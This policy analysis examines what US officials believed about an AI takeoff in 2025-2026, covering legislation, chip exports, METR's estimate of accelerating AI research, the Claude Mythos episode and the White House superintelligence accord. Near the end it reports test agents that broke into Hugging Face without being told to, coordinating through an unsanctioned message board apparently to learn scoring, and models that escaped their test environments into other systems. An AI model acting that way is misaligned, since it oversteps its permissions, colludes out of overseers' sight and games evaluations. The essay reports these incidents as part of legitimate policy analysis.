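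The act gives no date for AGI. It calls for forecasts over several "time horizons", so its drafters did not have to agree on one. It also does not define AGI, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) borrowed a definition from IBM to explain the term. Without a shared definition, two members could submit very different forecasts without disagreeing about the technology.

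The schedule suggests that Congress thought AGI plausible enough to plan for but did not expect it within months. The committee has to meet only once every three months, and its report is due on January 31, 2027, more than 13 months after Trump signed the act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calculates that the committee might meet only three or four times before then. It also notes that the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and that as of June 30, 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had created it.

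The same act also gives the Pentagon until January 2028 to assess the major AI systems it already uses. Basumallik and colleagues thought this timetable was hard to reconcile with the pace of AI progress, since developers release new frontier models many times a year. According to Lawfare, the act also requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. Biden's memorandum had identified the same danger.

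The steering committee is better evidence of the views of some members of Congress than of the views of Trump's officials. Congress passes a defense act every year, and a president who signs one accepts hundreds of provisions that his staff did not write. The Pentagon's leadership stressed speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend. Hegseth could have held that priority regardless of when he expected AGI to arrive.

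### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a single platform. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department had 270 days to show that the platform could work on at least one scientific problem.

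The Energy Department's stated goal was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which is less dramatic than the imminent breakthrough the comparison might suggest Trump expected. Doubling in a decade requires steady growth of about 7.2 percent a year. Few governments have tried to raise scientific productivity so quickly, but in a fast takeoff AI research might double in speed within months.

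The order's priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum computing and semiconductors, but not AI research. Better semiconductors could still speed up AI, and faster AI could then help design better semiconductors. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because factories take years to build. Trump's order thus relied on AI accelerating research, the first step in the usual argument for a takeoff, but did not assume that faster research would in turn accelerate AI.

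### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Only one of these measures, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, dealt directly with a takeoff. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. The bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department testing program before release. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing such a model without taking part.

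The testers would look for weapons risks and for loss of control, including models that deceive their operators. Hawley and Blumenthal also defined artificial superintelligence as a system that works independently for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and could improve itself in ways that escape human oversight. Unlike Biden's memorandum, the bill would require the Energy Department to study how likely this was and propose government responses, including nationalization.

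The bill's sponsors took the possibility of superintelligence seriously enough to propose compulsory tests and large fines, although they may have thought it unlikely and the bill does not predict when it will arrive. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025. Hawley's sponsorship still shows that Republicans did not all share one view of takeoff, so the fact that Trump's Action Plan does not mention takeoff cannot be read as the position of the whole party.

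## What Trump administration officials believed about takeoff in 2025

Trump's 2025 orders and plans do not mention takeoff, but several of his officials discussed it in posts and interviews. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, his AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "doomers" (people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe) had been wrong because they had counted on a rapid takeoff. His post is the clearest evidence that a senior official doubted a takeoff, though it came after most of the policy changes it might explain.

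### Sacks's argument

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post. Sacks reasoned as follows:

- Doomers predicted that the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave other models far behind and quickly become a superintelligence.
- If one model had done this, competitors could no longer overtake it.
- But the leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking each other with new releases.
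- Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, and none was becoming the best at everything.
- The prediction was therefore wrong.

Sacks thought AI models were still improving strongly in quality and price, and he called the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing at the frontier. He did not name them, but Lichtenberg (2025) listed eight candidates in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. Sacks also thought people would remain essential because they still had to set a model's goals, give it context and check its output. He considered predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

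Sacks was more worried that a dominant AI company would help the government censor people, and he thought several strong competitors would make this harder. He therefore had a political reason to welcome the clustering of models at similar levels of performance, apart from what it implied about takeoff.

Sacks cautioned in his post that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", a line Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* also quoted. He added that a few companies might come to dominate once the wave of investment ended, which would be ordinary market consolidation. He did not discuss the possibility that a takeoff might begin later.

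### Testing the inference

Sacks was right that companies could not keep overtaking each other if one had already achieved a runaway takeoff, so the clustering showed that none had by August 2025. But few people thought one had. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI agents are unreliable in mid-2025, and AI does not take over AI research until 2027.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a fast takeoff will eventually happen. The official expects to see clustering in 2025 with 90 percent probability if no takeoff is coming, and with 80 percent probability if one is coming but will start only after AI automates research. After seeing the clustering, the official should lower the estimate to (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 18 percent.

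The result is very different for someone who expected any takeoff to be visible by 2025. That person might give clustering only a 20 percent probability if a takeoff is coming, and the same calculation then gives about 5 percent. Sacks's evidence is therefore strong against an early takeoff with a single winner but weak against a later one.

All the leading developers could also accelerate together. Suppose one company is always three months behind another. While both gain one point a month on some scale of ability, their models are three points apart and the companies look closely matched. If AI research then lets both gain ten points a month, their models will be 30 points apart, though the lag is still three months.

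A takeoff with several competitors would avoid the monopoly that Sacks feared, but it could be more dangerous, because a company with a rival three months behind has less time to test a new model than one with no serious rival.

His other observations are weaker evidence. Skill in coding and running experiments might be enough for a model to speed up AI research, even if it isn't the best at everything. The model also wouldn't have to choose its own goals, because people could tell it to build a better model and it could do most of the work.

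### What can be said for Sacks

Some well-known accounts of takeoff predicted a single winner. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how one project could gain enough of a lead to dominate the world. Sacks's objection applies directly to such accounts, and officials who had heard no others had good reason to become more skeptical.

By August 2025, developers were already using AI to write some of their code. If AI's help with research were powerful enough to cause a takeoff, the company with the best coding model might have begun to pull ahead, but no company had. This evidence supports Sacks's view but is limited, because AI may need to reach a certain level of ability before its help matters much.

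AI companies often overtake one another, which also suggests that ideas spread quickly between them through published research, departing employees and the study of rivals' products. If ideas kept spreading as fast during a takeoff, no company could keep a long lead.

Sacks could also reply that a prediction nobody can test before the event is a poor basis for policy. If a takeoff is compatible with similar scores in 2025, and would also have been compatible with a widening gap, then believers have to name some other observation that would change their minds. A good candidate is how fast AI companies improve their own models, which outside evaluators can measure.

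His view was common at the time. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote confidently about AGI in January 2025 but was calling the term unhelpful by August. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted Sacks's text on Marginal Revolution, liked GPT-5 but thought it made both the destructive and the utopian scenarios less likely.

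### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Much better evidence on the speed of AI research became available in November 2026. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

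The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many test results into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the causes add together, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the earlier rate, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times that rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

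The exact size of the speed-up is uncertain, since different ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Readers can check the published part of the case but have to trust METR about the rest.

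Sacks's description of August 2025 is consistent with this evidence, because he wrote it during METR's slower baseline period. His confidence that takeoff was a mistaken idea now looks much less justified, because within about a year AI was probably speeding up AI research, the first step towards a takeoff.

A fast takeoff would require the rate to keep rising, not just to double. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that researchers could hit a bottleneck. Anthropic had removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot easily judge this crucial point.

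Mowshowitz also identified a problem with Sacks's reliance on released models. Those models alone could support the argument that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration was clear once Anthropic's recent internal models were included. Companies can therefore look evenly matched to the public even when one has better unreleased models.

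The evidence on whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals is mixed. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate. That could mean Anthropic was accelerating more than others, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely adjusted to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

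METR's findings surprised people who took takeoff far more seriously than Sacks did, so his failure to foresee the speed-up was not unusual. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

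### What other officials said

Other officials made statements about AI's future that are easy to confuse with Sacks's. The table sorts these statements by the four beliefs from the background section: timelines, takeoff speed, concentration and danger.

| Official | Date | Statement | Belief concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice president | May 2025 | AI will change work fairly slowly | Speed, but only of effects on jobs |
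| JD Vance | May 2025 | AI could destroy cybersecurity | Danger |
| Donald Trump | July 2025 | AI is like a baby that must be allowed to grow | None; a priority |
| David Sacks | August 2025 | Leading models cluster, so the rapid takeoff story was wrong | Speed and concentration |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House AI adviser | August 2025 | The idea of imminent AGI is harmful and effectively disproved | Timelines |
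| Donald Trump | September 2025 | AI could be wonderful but also dangerous | Danger |
| Michael Kratsios, science adviser | September 2025 | International bodies should not control AI | None; a priority |
| Dean Ball, former White House adviser | December 2025 | Superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years | Timelines |

Vance discussed AI at length with a New York Times columnist in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). His remark about slow change predicted how employers would use AI, not how fast AI companies could improve it. He was answering a question about whether AI would make workers obsolete, and argued that banks employed more tellers than when cash machines first appeared and that truck drivers might work safer hours for higher pay.

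Vance worried that AI could make people's bank accounts insecure and disrupt communications in space, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #117*. He said that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

This answer is strong evidence that at least one senior Trump official did not dismiss loss of control. Vance could have called the scenario unrealistic, but instead he gave a reason why stopping would be difficult. Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger safety measures, found the reply better than he had expected. But Vance did not say how likely he thought the scenario was.

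Vance's emphasis changed with his audience. On the day Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan, he appeared on All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race*, a program that Sacks co-hosted. He criticized the Biden administration's "safetyism" and said that people terrified of AI's problems would get the worst of them without the benefits. He listed consumer protection, privacy and censorship as problems, but did not mention the loss of control he had discussed with Douthat two months earlier.

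Vance also seems to have disagreed with Sacks about concentration. According to The Blaze, he told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that the United States was perhaps 12 months to two years ahead of China in critical hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He called six months "a lifetime" in AI and warned that if China caught up, the United States might never regain an edge. Sacks expected competitors to keep overtaking each other, which is compatible with Vance's view only if rivalry between countries works differently from rivalry between companies.

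After GPT-5 disappointed many users, Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction. He did not define "imminent". If he meant within a few months, GPT-5 was reasonable evidence for his view. But a single product, which OpenAI had designed partly to be cheap and fast, could not settle whether AGI would arrive within several years.

Later in 2025, an *AI 2027* co-author moved his AGI forecast back. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan reacted with annoyance. But even if AGI came a few years later than forecast, it would still arrive within the working life of many data centers. By November 2026, however, Mowshowitz thought AI research was several months ahead of the original scenario.

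Ball's views show that people who expect powerful AI do not always want strong rules. In October 2024 he and Kokotajlo wrote an article in TIME that called for more transparency at frontier companies. He joined the White House science office in April 2025, helped write the AI Action Plan and left in August. In December 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that superintelligence was very likely within 20 years, but that it was too early to regulate it. His beliefs and priorities resemble those of Government B in the background section's example.

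Trump and Kratsios revealed much less about their views. Trump said in July that foolish rules should not stop AI from growing. In September he told the UN General Assembly that AI could be dangerous and announced an effort to use it to enforce the ban on biological weapons. The next day, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. Neither man gave a timeline or discussed AI improving itself.

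Vance said in an answer about immigration on the All-In Podcast that officials held many different opinions and that Trump made the decisions. If the same was true of AI, Sacks's doubts affected policy only as far as Trump accepted them or left the matter to Sacks.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

Chip policy is a useful check on these statements because a government that expects a fast takeoff has reason to keep advanced chips from its rivals.

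Biden's Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before Trump took office. The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries were generally limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each through 2027, though trusted companies could obtain more.

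The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Commerce argued that advanced AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. It wanted companies to train and store the most capable models where the United States and its allies could protect them.

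This approach fits a belief that computing power would soon be strategically decisive. But the dangers Commerce named could arise without a takeoff, and Ben Buchanan later said that Biden's chip controls made sense without any assumptions about AGI.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and harm relations with the countries Biden had put in the middle group. The same day, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

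The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of whether Trump's officials wanted China to have advanced chips. It mainly benefited buyers in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where Trump announced a very large AI data center that week. Someone who expected a fast takeoff might have hesitated to put so much computing power abroad, or might have supported it to bring friendly countries and their money into an American-led group before China could recruit them.

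In July, Vance made a case on the All-In Podcast for an alliance of countries that shared American technology and weapons, an idea he said a foreign leader had suggested to him. On this reasoning, American chips would help hold the alliance together whether AI progressed quickly or slowly. Mowshowitz had questioned this kind of reasoning in May, arguing that selling chips might not create lasting influence because customers could easily switch between AI models and run almost any model on any suitable chip.

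### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with Biden's export limits. The H20 was much slower than Nvidia's best chips at training models but well suited to running them. That could matter in a takeoff, because automated AI researchers would be models running on large numbers of chips.

In April 2025 Trump's officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, which effectively stopped sales. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

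Trade negotiations explain the reversal of the H20 restriction better than a change in officials' view of takeoff does. Nothing in the public record suggests that they revised that view between April and July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a negotiating chip, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the reversal to an agreement on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. Lutnick also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

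On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 had more than six times the H20's processing power and was good at training models as well as running them. He continued to withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. When Commerce issued the formal rule in January 2026, it capped shipments of chips like the H200 to China at half the number sold in the United States.

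Each possible motive would lead one to expect a somewhat different policy:

| Motive | Policy one would expect | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Officials expected no takeoff | Sell chips freely unless there is some other danger | Partly: Trump allowed the H200 but withheld Blackwell |
| Revenue | Sell the most valuable chips | Partly: both deals raised money, but Blackwell would have raised more |
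| Trade bargaining | Change the rules as negotiations change | Well for the H20; plausibly for the H200, which followed an October truce with China |
| Keeping China dependent | Sell good chips but withhold the best | Well for both |

Revenue was probably a minor motive for the government. A 25 percent share of $10 billion in H200 sales would be $2.5 billion, less than 0.1 percent of annual federal spending. The other $7.5 billion would have mattered much more to Nvidia, which had campaigned for access to China and argued that it could spend the income on better chips.

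Keeping China dependent on Nvidia was a more ambitious aim. Sacks argued that if American companies left the Chinese market, Huawei would gain the money and customers it needed to become a serious global competitor. This strategy is easiest to defend if one expects a long commercial contest, in which market share in 2025 affects who leads in 2035. If takeoff began in 2027, China could use the chips immediately, and its future dependence on Nvidia might matter very little.

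The strategy also required China's cooperation, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to avoid the dependence that Lutnick had described. If they continued to support Huawei regardless of what Nvidia sold, the United States would have given China more computing power without gaining much influence in return.

Vance explained the policy on the All-In Podcast by saying that the United States should not give China its "very best stuff" because Chinese companies might steal the technology. Someone concerned about takeoff would also worry that China might use the chips to develop more powerful AI, even if it never learned to copy them. Vance did not mention this, which suggests that he was thinking about chips mainly as products. That view conflicts with his warning to Beck that the United States might never recover a lost lead.

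The H200 decision is harder than the other chip decisions to reconcile with a confident forecast of an early takeoff. Data centers commonly use such chips for about five years, so hardware sold in early 2026 could still be running in 2030. The H200 was also better than the H20 for training models, which made it more useful to a Chinese company trying to catch up.

Even so, an official could support the sale without thinking a fast takeoff was very unlikely. Suppose that losing a fast takeoff to China would do 100 units of harm, and that limited H200 sales would raise the chance of losing by five percentage points. An official who thinks a fast takeoff has a 50 percent chance of happening would put the expected harm at 0.5 × 0.05 × 100, or 2.5 units, and would sell the chips for a trade concession worth 3. This calculation is more plausible because the cap on shipments and the ban on Blackwell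 chips limited how much the sales could help China.

The timing also limits how much Sacks's post can explain. Trump withdrew the diffusion rule and approved H20 sales before GPT-5 came out, so disappointment with that model cannot have caused either decision. Sacks may already have had the same doubts and advised Trump accordingly, but officials at the time cited trade, markets and relations with other countries. Only the H200 decision came after his post, and by then Trump also had a truce with China to protect.

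## 2026: pre-release testing expands after Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. Within two months the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with three more developers, and Trump had signed an order inviting companies to show the government their models most capable of hacking early. The president, the party in power and the commerce secretary were the same as in 2025, but the evidence about AI was very different. This makes 2026 a useful test of the belief explanation, though an imperfect one, because public opinion and the balance among Trump's advisers also changed.

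### Claude Mythos Preview and the May agreements

Most large programs contain undiscovered flaws. An attacker has to find one and then write an exploit, a sequence of steps that uses the flaw to break in. Claude Mythos Preview could do both, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws. Every model had failed the hardest hacking challenges in the AI Safety Institute's tests of late 2024, so an official who relied on those results in 2025 had good reason to be surprised by Mythos.

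Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Their warning did not depend on a view about AGI, because it concerned a model that already existed.

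Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI then agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before public release. The Commerce Department announced the agreements on May 5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead the tests, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under revised terms, so it now had access to models from five developers.

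Later in May, Commerce removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that the testing continued.

### The order Trump cancelled and the one he signed

Trump's officials debated for months how the government should handle the most capable models, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. Some publicly compared the system they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reported. The comparison was misleading, because drug companies need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a new drug, whereas the May draft of the order expressly ruled out compulsory licenses for AI. The draft did ask developers to give the government access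 to certain models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE cited.

Trump planned to sign the draft on May 21 at an Oval Office event with technology executives. He cancelled because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead. White House officials and companies had raised concerns about the draft's effect on innovation, according to the consulting firm EY. On June 2 he signed a revised version without a ceremony, shortening the period to 30 days.

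Officials probably learned little about the danger from Mythos in those 12 days, but the burden on developers had fallen by two-thirds. If Trump objected to the length of the review, he thought early access was worth a month of a company's time but not three. That would mean he took the danger seriously but was willing to give up fairly little to reduce it. He may have objected to something else, though, since O'Brien noted on the day of the signing that it was unclear how much the two versions differed.

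### How Executive Order 14409 works

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
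3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The process is meant to let defenders, such as power companies, use a new model before criminals can, so that they have time to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. Other agencies would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defense, and the attorney general would prioritize prosecuting people who used AI to break into computers.

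The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although O'Brien and others described them as a review before public release. If a developer gave a model to the government on July 1, to partners on July 31 and to the public on September 30, officials would have it for three months before the public did.

The process is voluntary. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorizes a compulsory system of licenses or approvals for new models, so a developer can release a model without taking part. The White House added in a social media post that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would be government overreach.

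The label also depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or could automate much of AI research, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at breaking into computers. Biden's memorandum covered a much wider range of risks. The center could still test for biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements with developers.

The order put the NSA's director in charge of the most important decision and gave Commerce only a consulting role, through NIST. It did not mention the center, though Biden had made the center's predecessor the main government contact for testing. The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking tools, but it also uses such tools to spy. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the order's voluntary approach but told O'Brien that giving the agency's director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent".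 He feared the government might use that discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in court over a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several gaps. Developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could also attract spies, a problem Nancy Mace raised in 2024 about Biden's reporting rules.

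The Research Service also noted that some of the order's tasks resembled those in the Biden order Trump had revoked. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He was only partly right, because Trump had ended Biden's compulsory reports without restoring them, and the voluntary testing had never stopped. The White House still called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

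### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Later in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls ordinarily limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, but in this case Anthropic had to take both models offline. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. Both actions came within weeks of an order that disclaimed any system of approvals.

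The suspension did not breach the order. The sentence about licensing only prevents officials from reading section 3 as a source of new powers, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. The companies nevertheless learned that the testing framework was voluntary but other government actions might not be. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension would affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. Fear of another shutdown might push developers to take part in the reviews or make them reluctant to show officials a model that could cause alarm.

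The center had little influence on the outcome. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model a few days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities. But Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle among people close to Trump, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had a smaller role, although his department formally made the decision. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

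One explanation for the controls is that officials had become much more worried about hacking. They took a leading American model off the market even though the government says it wants to stay ahead of China, which is better evidence of their worry than public statements would be. Another explanation is that the administration disliked Anthropic and used the controls to hurt it. The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that dislike was not the whole reason, because OpenAI was on much better terms with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump.

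The episode also fits poorly with Lutnick's complaint a year earlier that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation, because his department was now citing a model's hacking ability to restrict a product more severely than Biden's Commerce Department ever had.

### More testing, but little money or influence

The center worked with more companies in 2026, but other events that year weakened it. In April it chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as its head. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, and Fall took over. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. But NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the halt began after that assessment, allowed exceptions or later ended.

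A halt to publication is hard to interpret. Officials may have grown more worried about hacking and decided to publish less, since a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. They may also have wanted to spare companies embarrassment or control the message. Outsiders lost their best means of checking what the center tested for. Checking had already been difficult in 2025, when both of the center's detailed public evaluations were of Chinese models.

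The center's regular budget was $10 million, no more than NIST had set aside for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024. A loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its money for the year to about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute had a little under $90 million, almost six times as much, and more than three times the staff. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. The center may have found some that the companies did not publish, but the published findings are consistent with the difference in resources.

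Some members of Congress wanted to do more. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put the center's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and have the center license private auditors of frontier models. Transformer reported that a dispute over how far the draft should override state laws had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

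In August, the administration finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell where the NSA set the threshold for a covered model, how many models have met it, or how much of the work the center does. Before the framework was finished, Transformer relayed reports that the center would have a "crucial" role.

### The July break-ins and the September accord

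Mythos had shown what a person might do with a capable model. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

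By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta had also disclosed that a model got beyond its test environment.

On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the center test its models, was not among the signatories. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of protection:

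- Internal controls: monitoring what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team: checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator: making an independent assessment of the same controls.
- A committee of independent board members: receiving reports from all of these people and making sure that the company acts on them.

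The internal controls are meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". This last risk is close to what Biden's memorandum called system autonomy, a category Lutnick's staff had left out of the center's mandate in June 2025. The accord also applies during training, whereas Trump's June order covered models nearly ready for release. The accord was the first AI safety document Trump signed in his second term that dealt with the possibility that American models might act against their operators' wishes.

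The accord was also much weaker than a law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators might make the measures binding.

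Politics is an obvious alternative explanation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in the week of September 17, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI down would be good. Many communities also opposed new data centers, which created a problem for Republicans before the midterm elections on November 3, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump presented the accord to reporters on the White House driveway, with the executives behind him, and took questions for about half an hour.

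### "Super Intelligence" and an unchanged mandate

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In most writing about takeoff, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, so the new term could suggest that Trump now expected such systems.

However, the order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to everything that an existing federal statute defines as AI, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so a program that recommends films counts as "Super Intelligence" in a federal report. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition, according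 to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

The Commerce Department said the new term better reflected the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". This shows that officials wanted to convey fast progress, as they had in 2025. The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will win. Someone who expected a takeoff would care much less about market share than about who first built a system that could improve itself.

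Outside government, some people used the term in its stronger sense. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applied it to agents that outperform human experts in several ways and might soon do so in everything. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026), he wrote that superintelligence had become an urgent question of national readiness because such systems might automate their own research. Trump's order contains no such argument.

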